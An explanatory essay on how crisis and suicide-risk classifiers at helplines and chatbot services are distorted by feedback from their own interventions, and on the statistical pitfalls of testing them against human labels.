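Once a service starts using a crisis classifier, each flag can change what a counsellor does, what happens to the person and what they write next. Those changes enter the service's archive, which developers then use to retrain and test the classifier. This feedback loop can make the classifier look much better or worse than it is.

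### One classifier, four sets of results

Suppose 10,000 people chat with a service, and 500 of them would come to serious harm if nobody helped. A classifier flags 1,000 of the people, including 400 of those 500, so its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. The developer can't measure these figures directly, because some of the people get help and the developer can't see what would have happened without it. The precision and recall that the developer does measure depend on what it counts as a true case.

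| What counts as a true case | True cases among the flagged | True cases in total | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that would happen without help | 400 | 500 | 40% | 80% |
| Harm that happens despite help | 200 | 300 | 20% | 67% |
| Escalation by staff | 520 | 520 | 52% | 100% |
| A reviewer's verdict on flagged chats only | 400 | 400 | 40% | 100% |

The classifier makes the same decisions in all four rows. In the second row, help averts half of the 400 harms. In the third, staff escalate all 400 chats linked to those harms and 120 false alarms, but no unflagged chats. In the fourth, reviewers judge every flagged chat correctly but never read the unflagged ones.

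### When help prevents the harm

The classifier looks worse when its flags prevent more harm. If help averted three-quarters of the 400 harms instead of half, recorded precision would fall to 10% and recall to 50%.

The same problem occurs in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours. When clinicians prevent the drop with fluids and hydrocortisone, the prediction looks wrong. The models that prompt the most successful treatment can therefore have the lowest accuracy, and clinicians may stop using them.

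Retraining can make this misleading score harmful. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson et al., 2020) gives the example of flu vaccination. A high risk of flu leads to widespread vaccination, which makes flu look much less risky. Anyone who reassessed the risk from the new figures alone might conclude that nobody needs the vaccine.

A crisis classifier could make the same mistake. Suppose it flags chats with a risk of harm above 30%, and the 1,000 chats it flags have, as a group, a 40% risk without help and a 20% risk with it. A second version, trained on the records of people who got help, would estimate their risk at 20% and stop flagging them. Their risk would then return to 40%, and a third version would start flagging them again. Each time a version stopped flagging this group, 200 more people would be harmed.

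Liley and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can settle into this kind of oscillation. They also show that a developer who adopts a better fitting method can still get a less accurate model, because the data have changed in the meantime, so an organisation might reject a good update.

The best-known figures come from a simulation by researchers at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan, who used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions to study what happens when hospitals act on predictions. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A death-prediction model built after the hospital had started using a kidney-injury model lost 8% to 15%.

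The second result matters to any service with several classifiers. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that preventing one condition can also prevent a death that would have followed from it. Similarly, a child abuse classifier might get a teenager to safety and so prevent a suicide attempt. The records used to train the suicide classifier would then understate how dangerous the teenager's situation had been.

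*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) provides one useful set of measurements from a working suicide-risk model. The model, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, uses patients' health records to predict suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, about 1 in 19 of the patients it identified went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide, a precision of about 5%. In February 2021, precision fell abruptly to 1 in 136, or 0.7%.

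That was mostly a change in the base rate, though it looks like a feedback loop. The hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the figure was 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Successful prevention would also lower precision a little, but so could chance, and the data aren't enough to separate the two effects.

Most helplines never learn whether a texter later came to harm, so interventions would affect their training data mainly through the ratings that counsellors give at the end of a conversation. If a flag gets someone to a counsellor sooner and the counsellor calms them down, the final rating may be "low risk". The next classifier would then learn to treat similar opening messages as low risk. This is plausible given how helplines work, but nobody seems to have measured it.

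### When the flag produces the label

In the third row of the table, recall is perfect because staff escalate only flagged chats. The 100 people the classifier missed count as safe, and 120 false alarms count as real emergencies. Retraining on these labels would improve the test results while teaching the next classifier to repeat the first one's mistakes.

Researchers at both Sahar and Crisis Text Line have used decisions to escalate a conversation as labels, but they haven't tested whether a classifier's flags influenced those decisions. The way the labels are made clearly creates this risk, but its size is unknown.

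A flag can also affect the labels less directly. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* suggests that a model could remind an operator to complete a structured risk assessment. This is a sensible use, but flagged calls would then tend to have complete answers, while others would still have gaps. The researchers had to drop some calls because of such gaps, so the model's flags would partly determine which calls its successor was trained on.

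In medicine, a prediction can bring about the harm it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't get ECMO and die, so the retrained model puts the chance of survival for similar patients at zero.

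Testing the model's accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes another hypothetical case, in which a hospital reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond to it best. The survival gap between the two groups widens, which makes them even easier to tell apart, so the model's AUC stays good.

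Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a change in AUC can show whether such a policy helped, but only under strict conditions. The model must use a single yes-or-no feature, and the hospital must have treated either everyone or no one before introducing it. If no one got treatment before and high-risk patients now do, a fall in AUC means the treatment helped and a rise means it did harm.

For a helpline, this would mean that a classifier could appear better at predicting harm if the police visits it triggered left people worse off. The exact result doesn't carry over, because counsellors were already helping some people before the classifier was introduced, but it is still a good reason not to treat a rising AUC as proof that a service is improving.

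### When nobody reads the other chats

Reviewing only suspicious messages saves a great deal of work. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) describes building a classifier this way. The company trained it on posts that friends and relatives had reported, using its trained reviewers' decisions. Facebook called it a breakthrough to use, as safe examples, reported posts that reviewers had judged not to show someone at risk, such as exaggerated complaints about homework.

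This choice provides difficult examples. Almost any model can tell a suicidal post from a post about a holiday, but it needs difficult examples to learn the difference between despair and a figure of speech. However, reviewers never judged the posts that nobody reported, so people with no attentive friends, or whose friends didn't understand what they meant, would be missing from the crisis examples.

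Facebook's account shows that its training data were selective, but not what happened to later versions of the classifier. If a company adds its reviewers' verdicts on posts the classifier flagged to the training data, each new version will mostly learn to make finer distinctions among the kinds of posts that the previous one already flagged.

In the fourth row of the table, precision is correct because reviewers read every flagged chat, but recall appears to be 100% only because nobody looked for missed cases. If the developer labels all 9,000 unread chats as safe, only about 1% of those labels are wrong, but these 100 missed cases are a fifth of all the people in danger. Leaving the unread chats out of training avoids the wrong labels, but the next classifier then learns nothing from the cases the last one missed.

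### When the flag changes the rest of the chat

A flag can also change the text of a conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes moving sensitive conversations to safer models. ChatGPT also directs people who express suicidal intent to a helpline, and OpenAI automatically blocks replies that its classifiers identify as unsafe.

After such an intervention, the transcript may contain a helpline number and a different model's style of writing. A classifier trained on whole conversations could learn to recognise these instead of the user's distress, much as the model trained on Crisis Text Line's emergency conversations may have learned to recognise rescues in progress. In a new conversation, these clues appear only after something has already detected the danger.

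Users may also change what they write. Someone who sees a banner may stop writing, change the subject, or insist that they are fine to make the banner go away. False reassurance is especially awkward for training because it appears in conversations that may still involve danger.

Even when no conversation is flagged, a chatbot company changes its data whenever it updates the chatbot. OpenAI estimates that one update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses about self-harm and suicide by 65%. People respond to what a chatbot writes, so as its responses change, older transcripts gradually become a worse guide to current conversations. OpenAI has documented the interventions and the updates but hasn't published any measurement of their effect on its classifiers.

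### When people change what they disclose

People also learn what triggers a response. On social media, some write "unalive" instead of "kill" to get around moderation. A helpline counsellor who understands the word can still label the conversation correctly, and the next classifier can learn the word from that label. If a chatbot company reviews only flagged chats, a chat with a new code word may not be flagged, and then nobody will review it and label it correctly. The workaround can therefore stay hidden much longer in a chatbot's data than in a helpline's.

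Other people say nothing at all. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who once hid her own suicidal thoughts, argues in *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025) that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it notified anyone, including the police or helpline staff. She thinks confiding in a chatbot that responds safely is better than being alone with such thoughts.

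There is good evidence that people hide suicidal thoughts from professionals. Freedenthal cites a study in which 48% of American adults who had considered suicide said they had hidden it from a therapist or doctor. In an Australian study of young people with suicidal thoughts, 39% had not told their therapist. Research on people who died by suicide found that about two-thirds had denied having suicidal thoughts in the week before they died.

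People have many reasons to hide suicidal thoughts, including shame and a wish not to be stopped. Freedenthal writes that many fear someone will call emergency services and the police will take them to a psychiatric hospital against their will. Someone who has been through this has reason to say less next time.

The comments under her article show how some people adapt. One reader tells every health professional in advance that they will always deny having suicidal thoughts. Another, who uses a chatbot like a therapist, would respond to notifications by switching to a private AI or running one on his own computer. These alternatives are already available, though comments on a website don't show how common such responses are.

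Freedenthal's prediction that some people would go silent seems right, though her evidence can't show how many. The figures on concealment come from people talking to professionals, and they don't compare services that notify others with services that don't. The effect should also depend on the kind of notification. OpenAI's Trusted Contact alerts someone the user has chosen, which is much less frightening than an unexpected visit from the police. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

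Interventions may also silence some groups more than others. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a study of suicide prediction from health records, warns that the harm from police "wellness" checks may differ between groups. If people in some groups have more to fear from the police, they may disclose less, and a classifier trained on their conversations would have fewer examples of how they express distress.

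This might not show up in a test. Suppose 100 of the 500 people in danger stop mentioning it, and reviewers judge the danger from the text alone. If the classifier flags 320 of the other 400, its recorded recall is still 80%, but it finds only 64% of the people in danger. The service would also count a fifth fewer crises and might take this as progress.

OpenAI's estimates need the same caution. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and noted that the figure might change as its methods and users' behaviour changed. A lower figure next year could mean that fewer users were suicidal, that fewer of them said so, or that OpenAI had changed how it counted.

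### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a mathematical account that covers all these loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Let θ be a model's settings, and let *D*(θ) be the distribution of conversations and outcomes that results when a service uses that model. If ℓ(*z*; θ) is the model's error on an example *z*, retraining produces the settings

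θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θₜ).

The developer picks the settings with the lowest average error on data that the last model helped to produce. Standard machine-learning theory assumes that the data distribution *D* stays the same whichever model the developer picks. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) studies a narrower case, in which the chance of an outcome depends on a person's features and on the prediction they receive. For the flagged group in the worked example, that chance is 20% with a flag and 40% without one.

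If retraining keeps returning the same model, the model has reached a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

*s* < γ/β.

Here *s* measures how far the data move when the model's settings change, γ how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and β how strongly a change in the data affects the direction in which the developer should adjust the model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *s*β/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

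The proof holds only if the error has a single, sharply curved minimum. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, so the theorem gives no guarantee for most modern classifiers. Simple models such as Sahar's logistic regression can be made to meet it more easily, but they too can fail to settle if interventions change the data too much.

Stability is also less desirable than it sounds. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a person whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Doctors give more treatment to people with higher scores, and the person's score settles at 30%.

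Suppose, for example, that a score of 60% brings full treatment and lower scores bring proportionally less. The first model gives the person a score of 50%, so they get a lot of treatment and their risk falls to about 17%. The second model therefore gives a score of 17%, so they get less treatment and their risk rises to 39%. The scores keep swinging by smaller amounts until they reach 30%, where the person gets half the full treatment and their risk is exactly 30%.

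The developer now has a model that predicts this person's risk exactly but leaves it three times as high as it could have been. More data from the same system will only confirm the score. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason. A developer can check for stability by collecting new data and seeing whether retraining improves the model. Checking whether a completely different model would do better is much harder, because none of the data were collected with that model in use.

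Economists argued about a version of this problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecast can still come true after publication. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast matches the outcome it causes. The patient's 30% is a forecast of this kind, and it shows that a forecast can be correct without helping anyone.

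Choosing the model with the lowest error after deployment instead can be worse. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups, in which predictions push outcomes in the direction predicted. Suppose that without predictions 60% of one group and 40% of the other would have the outcome, and that for each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, the true figure moves 0.3 points in the same direction.

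The stable model predicts about 64% and 36%, which match the true rates when it is used. A model that predicts 75% and 25% has a lower average squared error, 0.225 instead of 0.230, even though the true rates when it is used are 67.5% and 32.5%. Its exaggerated predictions push the true rates closer to 100% and 0%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict.

A model can reduce its error by changing the outcomes it predicts, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning. If the outcome were self-harm, a model could reduce its error partly by putting some people in more danger. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) measures how far this kind of optimisation shifts the rate of an outcome from what it would have been if the predictions had not influenced it. A crisis service needs a measure like this more than a small gain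 in accuracy, since its purpose is to reduce harm.

### Recording interventions and cutting the text

The first remedy is to log every intervention. ACP Internist reports that the researchers who ran the intensive-care simulation recommended tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, because most proposed corrections depend on this information. A helpline's log should include the score, the classifier version, the threshold, the time of the flag and what staff did next. If counsellors also recorded their own view of the danger before seeing the score, the developer would have a label less influenced by the flag.

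A log can't supply the missing outcomes. In the worked example, 800 of the 1,000 people flagged come to no harm. Help protected 200 of them, and the other 600 would have been safe without it, but the log can't show who belongs to which group. The log is also sensitive and needs at least as much protection as the conversations.

Balcarcel and colleagues discuss prediction under intervention, which estimates a person's risk with and without treatment. Developers can try this with ordinary records by comparing similar people who did and didn't get help. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to help and the outcome. Counsellors notice hesitation and remember earlier contacts, so they may escalate one of two chats that look the same in the archive. A developer who ignored this could conclude that escalation causes harm, when staff had recognised the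 more dangerous case.

Another remedy is to train only on text written before the flag, which removes the banner, the helpline number and the counsellor's attempt to find out where someone is. This is easy to do, and it matches the task better, because a deployed classifier has to decide before any of these appear.

However, cutting the text can make a chat's length a clue to its label. If the developer cuts flagged chats after eight messages but keeps all forty messages of the unflagged ones, the next classifier can learn to treat short chats as dangerous. The developer should cut unflagged chats at similar points. Cutting the text also doesn't change the labels, so the next classifier can still learn to predict what the old one led staff to do.

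Leaving out the later part of each chat will also remove some useful text. Levi-Belz and colleagues found that talk of a specific plan with intent already predicted imminent risk in the first quarter of each of Sahar's chats, with an odds ratio of 1.56, compared with 1.77 for whole chats. Loneliness tended to emerge later. A developer could keep the later text for research but leave it out when training a classifier for early detection.

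### Reading a random sample of unflagged chats

To estimate how many people a classifier misses, someone has to read chats that it didn't flag. In the worked example, a random sample of 900 of the 9,000 unflagged chats would contain about 10 of the 100 misses. Multiplying the count by ten gives the right answer on average, but a count this small can vary a lot by chance. The 95% range runs from roughly 50 to 180 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 69% to 89%.

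That is still a great improvement on a recorded recall of 100%, but reading the sample would take 150 hours at ten minutes per chat. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* recommends telling helpline staff how many extra reviews a model will create each week before they start using it. A service should include the audit in that estimate.

The reviewers also have to be very accurate. If they mistook 1% of the safe chats for crises, they would add about nine false positives to the ten real crises and nearly double the estimate. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss.

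The developer can estimate the number of misses more precisely, without reading more chats overall, by reading a larger share of those that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged chats. Reading 450 of these and 450 of the other 8,000, and giving more weight to misses found in the larger group, would cut the standard error from about 30 misses to about 21. Reading only the highest-scoring chats would overlook any message in unfamiliar code that scored very low.

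Random audits are much less practical for chatbots. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent. If its classifiers caught 80% of these, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 unflagged messages to find one miss. Nearly all of them would be private messages from people who had given no sign of danger. A company could reduce this intrusion by auditing conversations that users had agreed to donate, but those users may differ from the people its classifiers miss.

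An audit can also uncover someone who still needs help. Reading the sample months later avoids the question of whether to contact them, but the delay is hard to defend if the service could have read the sample the same day. A quick audit should come with a plan for responding, and the log should record any response, since it changes the outcome like any other intervention.

### Withholding or varying the intervention

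Only a comparison with people who didn't get the intervention can show directly what would have happened without it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose training the next version on a holdout set, a random group of people for whom nobody calculates a risk score. Developers can't substitute people who had high scores but didn't get the intervention, because there was probably a reason they didn't get it.

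Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that using a holdout set sounds unethical, but they argue that an inaccurate score harms everyone who relies on it, while a holdout set limits the harm to a small group. Under their assumptions, the total harm under the best holdout strategy grows more slowly than the population, so a population eight times as large would see only about four times the harm.

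In the worked example, if the service withheld flags from a random 1,000 of its 10,000 chats as a holdout set, about 50 of the people in those chats would be in danger. The classifier would have flagged 40 of them, and help would have saved 20. If a badly retrained classifier stopped flagging anyone, 200 people would lose the help that would have saved them. On these invented numbers, the holdout set does much less damage, but the service would knowingly leave 20 people to be harmed. The service could also keep the old classifier for longer or use an audit.

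Whether a holdout set is acceptable depends on what care the people in it still receive. In Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example, doctors use a score to decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Women in the holdout set still get the best care available without the score. A helpline could also use a holdout set if counsellors still answered everyone in it promptly and judged the danger themselves. A chatbot user may have no one else in the conversation, so withholding the flag could mean withholding all human help. A service should not withhold the flag for someone who has clearly said they are about to act.

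Randomly varying decisions is easier to justify in borderline cases. If the threshold is 0.30, a service could flag a random half of the chats that score between 0.25 and 0.35, since it has little reason to believe that a chat scoring 0.31 is more dangerous than one scoring 0.29. It could also compare two versions of a banner. *Actions Have Consequences* similarly proposes testing interventions to detect whether predictions change outcomes. However, experiments near the threshold can't show what would happen to the people with the highest scores, whom the service most needs to understand.

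The more staff trust a classifier, the harder it is to learn from ordinary records about the people it scores as high-risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated clinicians who ignored a model, treated patients in proportion to their predicted risk, or treated nearly everyone scored above 50% and almost no one below. When risks changed most among high-risk patients, greater trust meant that the monitoring data contained more of the patients whose risk had changed less. The model could therefore get worse for the patients in most danger, and the hospital could be slow to notice.

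Forced interventions raise a different ethical problem because they may themselves cause harm. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* argues that suicide-prediction models are too imprecise for deciding on coercive measures such as involuntary psychiatric holds. A service therefore shouldn't send police to borderline cases at random just to improve its data. It could compare milder options, such as a call from a counsellor and an offer to contact someone the person trusts, as long as staff can step in whenever the danger becomes clear.

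## Testing a detector against human judgement

A crisis classifier is hard to test, even if the service never acts on its flags, because messages from people in crisis are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Almost all the messages in a random sample will therefore be safe. Collecting messages any other way changes the base rate, which changes the classifier's precision.

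### One message in two thousand

At OpenAI's rate, a million messages include 500 true cases. A classifier with 95% recall would find 475 of them. Its precision then depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of other messages that it wrongly flags.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 32% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 83% |

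At the 1% rate, reviewers who spent a minute on each flag would need about 175 hours for every million messages, which helps explain why the small OpenAI team that Pulitzer Center described couldn't keep up. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 2,100 safe messages.

A test therefore needs many safe messages. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 1,000 of them, its false-alarm rate could still plausibly be 0.3%, because a classifier with that rate would raise none on 1,000 safe messages about 5% of the time. At 0.3%, six out of seven flags would be wrong. To rule out a rate above 0.01%, the developer would need to test about 30,000 safe messages and get no false alarms.

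True cases are harder to collect. A random sample needs about 200,000 messages to contain 100 of them, and reading those messages at ten seconds each would take more than 550 hours. Even then, if the classifier found 90 of the 100 cases, its true recall could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.5 million people among a billion. This base rate is three times the one for messages, but a classifier that scores every message has many chances to be wrong about each person. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message, someone who sends 50 messages a week has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. Among a million such users, the classifier would wrongly flag nearly 49,000. Even if it found all 1,500 true cases, its precision would be only 3%.

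Errors probably aren't independent, since one crime writer may set off dozens of false alarms and most people none. The real figure should therefore be better than an estimate that assumes independence. A precision figure means little unless the company specifies whether it counted messages, conversations or people.

OpenAI's estimates also depend on its own detectors. Suppose the true rate were 0.03% of messages, and a detector found 80% of those cases and wrongly flagged 0.026% of the rest. It would flag 0.05% of all messages, and about half of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a lot, and accepts that it has to tolerate some false alarms to get useful recall. It doesn't say whether it corrected the estimates for false alarms, and it seems not to have published newer estimates.

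### How far experts agree

Someone also has to decide which messages are true cases. OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not who was at risk. If they approved of about half the responses, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

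In *Between Help and Harm*, four experts with backgrounds in psychology, mental health and lived experience assigned each of 206 user messages to one of six crisis categories or to "no crisis". Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. Some of the disagreement may have been between neighbouring categories, such as anxiety and risk-taking, which wouldn't matter for a classifier that only had to detect a crisis. The messages came from public datasets, some of them synthetic. The researchers kept only the user's side of each conversation, so the experts had less context than a counsellor would.

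The best of three language models, GPT-4o mini, had an average kappa of 0.645 with the experts, compared with 0.553 between pairs of experts. A model can get the higher kappa by matching the experts' consensus, without being better than they are. If each expert departs from the consensus on a random 20% of yes-or-no judgements, two experts will agree 68% of the time, but a model that always gives the consensus answer will agree with each expert 80% of the time. Such a model is more typical than any one expert, but if the experts tend to underestimate the same kind of message, the model will too.

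### A good average at krisenchat

Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, published one of the more thorough tests on real helpline conversations. They used 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, the German chat service, with people aged 14 to 25. Three trained raters applied the C-SSRS and settled their disagreements by discussion. They divided the sessions into three classes:

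- not suicidal;
- suicidal ideation, meaning a wish to be dead or non-specific thoughts of suicide;
- advanced suicidal engagement, which includes thinking about a method, intending to act, preparing and attempting.

The team trained a neural network on 1,011 sessions and tested it on the other 337. Its average AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a simpler model that relied on individual words.

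| Class | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not suicidal | 0.96 | 100% | 97% |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.85 | 65% | 71% |
| Advanced suicidal engagement | 0.87 | 72% | 69% |

The average combines an easy task with a hard one. The network recognised every non-suicidal session but often confused the two suicidal classes. Judging from the published figures, it put about a third of the ideation sessions in the advanced class and about a quarter of the advanced sessions in the ideation class. A helpline would need the network to tell these two classes apart to know whom to answer first.

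The easy task was also easier than it would be in practice. The team left out sessions that were too short to assess or ended early, which a working classifier would have to score. It also replaced any session meant as a non-suicidal example that turned out to include suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm.

The precision figures need even more care, because the team repeated sessions from the smaller classes until the test set had 420 sessions, a third in each class. If 850 of 1,000 sessions were not suicidal, 120 involved ideation and 30 were advanced, the network with the same error rates would find about 22 of the advanced sessions and wrongly label about 39 ideation sessions as advanced. Its precision for the advanced class would be 36% instead of 69%.

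The team also stopped training when accuracy on the test set stopped improving, which favoured a version that happened to suit those 337 sessions. The usual remedy is to make such choices with a separate validation set and keep the test set until the end. The published 95% interval for the ideation AUC of 0.85 is also plainly a mistake, since it runs from 0.97 to 0.86.

### Does a score of 30% mean 30%?

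A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 30% of the sessions that it gives a 30% chance of being advanced should actually be advanced. The AUC can't test this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but make the scores badly wrong.

The Brier score is a common measure that takes calibration into account. It is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the truth, where a true case counts as 1 and any other case as 0. A classifier score of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04 for a true case and 0.64 for a false one, so a lower Brier score is better. The krisenchat network's Brier score was 0.10, and the word-based model's was 0.18. Giving each of the three classes a one-third chance every time would result in 0.22.

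By that measure the network did well, but its scores for the two suicidal classes were too low above 0.5 and too high below it. Thomas and colleagues conclude that it needs recalibration before clinical use. To recalibrate it, a developer checks how many new sessions at each score are true cases and adjusts the scores to match. For example, if 60% of the sessions scored at 0.5 are true cases, the developer changes that score to 0.6. The new sessions should include each class in its natural proportion, because equal classes would set the scores as if a third of all sessions were advanced.

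The same problem affects net benefit, a measure that weighs true cases found against false alarms. For *n* sessions and a threshold *p*,

net benefit = (true flags / *n*) − (false flags / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*).

The last factor sets how much a false alarm counts. If staff choose a threshold of 0.20, they accept four false alarms for each true case, so each false alarm counts as a quarter of a true case. The network's net benefit for the advanced class was between 0.20 and 0.25 at thresholds from 0.15 to 0.30, better than flagging everyone or no one. But net benefit cannot exceed the base rate, which was a third in this test. At a helpline where 3% of sessions are advanced, it could be at most 0.03, so the published figures don't apply there.

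### Nearly the same AUC, many more misses

The older SafeUT study by Broadbent and colleagues kept the service's natural mix of cases, so its model's precision is easier to interpret. The team compared its neural network with a simpler model that used single words and pairs of words.

| | Neural network | Word-based model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 62% | 40% |
| Precision | 60% | 76% |

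Someone who looked only at the AUCs might choose the simpler model because it is cheaper to run, but that model would miss three in five of the higher-risk conversations. Lowering its threshold would raise its recall but reduce its precision somewhat. To compare the models fairly, the team would have had to report the recall of both at the same precision.

Some of the neural network's misses may be less worrying than they seem. Of the 32 that reviewers reread, 24 included some discussion of suicide, but in 20 the person's original concern was largely resolved by the end. In one, the network's score was high while the person was in distress, then fell as the crisis eased and the conversation turned casual.

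A test that scores only finished conversations can count a miss where a live system would have raised the alarm halfway through. But a live system has more chances to raise false alarms. A realistic test would replay each conversation one message at a time, record when the score first passed the threshold, and count every alarm, including those in conversations that turned out to be safe.

### Disclosures that look like jokes

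Helpline tests include few jokes about suicide, but a classifier for teenagers' everyday messages has to handle them constantly. *Triaging Casual From Critical* (Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues, 2026) used private Instagram messages that 151 people aged 13 to 21 had donated to research. Annotators found 1,224 conversations that mentioned suicide or self-harm, divided them by topic into 2,019 segments, and labelled each segment as a personal disclosure, a discussion of someone else, or a joke or exaggeration.

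The best model detected mentions of suicide or self-harm in messages with 98% recall and 99% precision. When the team removed the obvious keywords, recall was 95%, but precision fell to 80%. Deciding what the person meant was harder. When the model read single messages, it identified genuine disclosures with 73% recall and 86% precision. When it also read the rest of the segment, usually 15 to 20 messages, recall rose to 79% and precision fell to 83%.

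The model's most common mistake, and one of its most dangerous, was classifying disclosures as jokes. This accounted for 39 of the 83 errors that the team analysed, while only 15 were jokes classified as disclosures. Overall accuracy, which rose from 89% to 91% with context, counts both kinds of error equally.

Some of the most useful context came from friends' replies. A friend begging the writer to stay alive made it clear that a message was serious, while laughter suggested that another wasn't. Conversations with a chatbot lack this clue. The chatbot replies, but its reply depends on whether it detected the danger, so a classifier that relied on the reply could repeat the chatbot's mistake.

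The model's precision elsewhere is hard to predict because the paper is inconsistent about the number of disclosures. The text gives 1,262 disclosures and 498 jokes, but a table swaps the two numbers. The base rate of disclosures was therefore either 63% or 25%. Both are far higher than the rate in a teenager's ordinary messages, since every segment already mentioned suicide or self-harm.

### Obvious phrases that good models miss

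All these tests compare the classifier's output with human labels. Low and colleagues call this criterion validity, meaning agreement with a standard that people already trust. The first study in *Text Psychometrics* shows that a model can score well on this measure and still have poor content validity, meaning that it misses many of the ways people express a problem.

The team tested several methods on Crisis Text Line conversations about 13 issues, including suicide, bullying and eating problems. For each issue, half the test conversations had the counsellor's tag for it and half didn't. A panel of clinicians also rated phrases by how typical they were of an issue. The team gave the same models the phrases that every clinician had given the top rating, and counted how many the models recognised. "I'm a burden", for example, is an obvious way to express feeling like a burden.

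| Method | Average AUC | Obvious phrases found | Found for the worst issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose word list, trained on 4,000 conversations | 0.82 | 77% | 40% |
| Similarity to one typical phrase | 0.82 | 51% | 16% |
| Similarity to many typical phrases | 0.82 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B, a small language model | 0.82 | 91% | 50% |
| Gemma 2B, a smaller one | 0.61 | 92% | 40% |

Four of the methods had the same AUC, but the share of obvious phrases they found ranged from 51% to 100%. An ordinary test set does not reveal this difference because common phrases affect the score much more than rare ones. Low and colleagues point out that a classifier for eating problems can score well while missing the word "anorexia" if few people in the test use it.

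The phrase test has its own weaknesses. The method that found every phrase did so partly because the team had given it the list that the test phrases came from. The test also includes no safe phrases, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Gemma 2B found 92% of the phrases, but its AUC of 0.61 shows that it was not much better than chance at sorting real conversations. A developer should use the phrase test alongside an ordinary one. The phrase test is easy to repeat with every new version, and it can show when retraining has made the classifier miss basic phrases it used to catch.

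Larger models did better. GPT-4o had an average AUC of 0.91 on Reddit posts and found 94% of the phrases. Low and colleagues didn't test it on the helpline's conversations because they would have had to send private text to an outside company. Current models would probably do better still.

### Keeping the test separate from the training

A random split of the conversations can put the same person in both the training and the test data, which makes the test too easy. The Instagram data had 2,019 segments from 151 people, or about 13 per person. If a developer put a random 20% of segments in the test set, someone with 13 segments would have about a 95% chance of having at least one there, and would almost certainly have others in the training set. None of the four studies reports keeping each person's conversations together.

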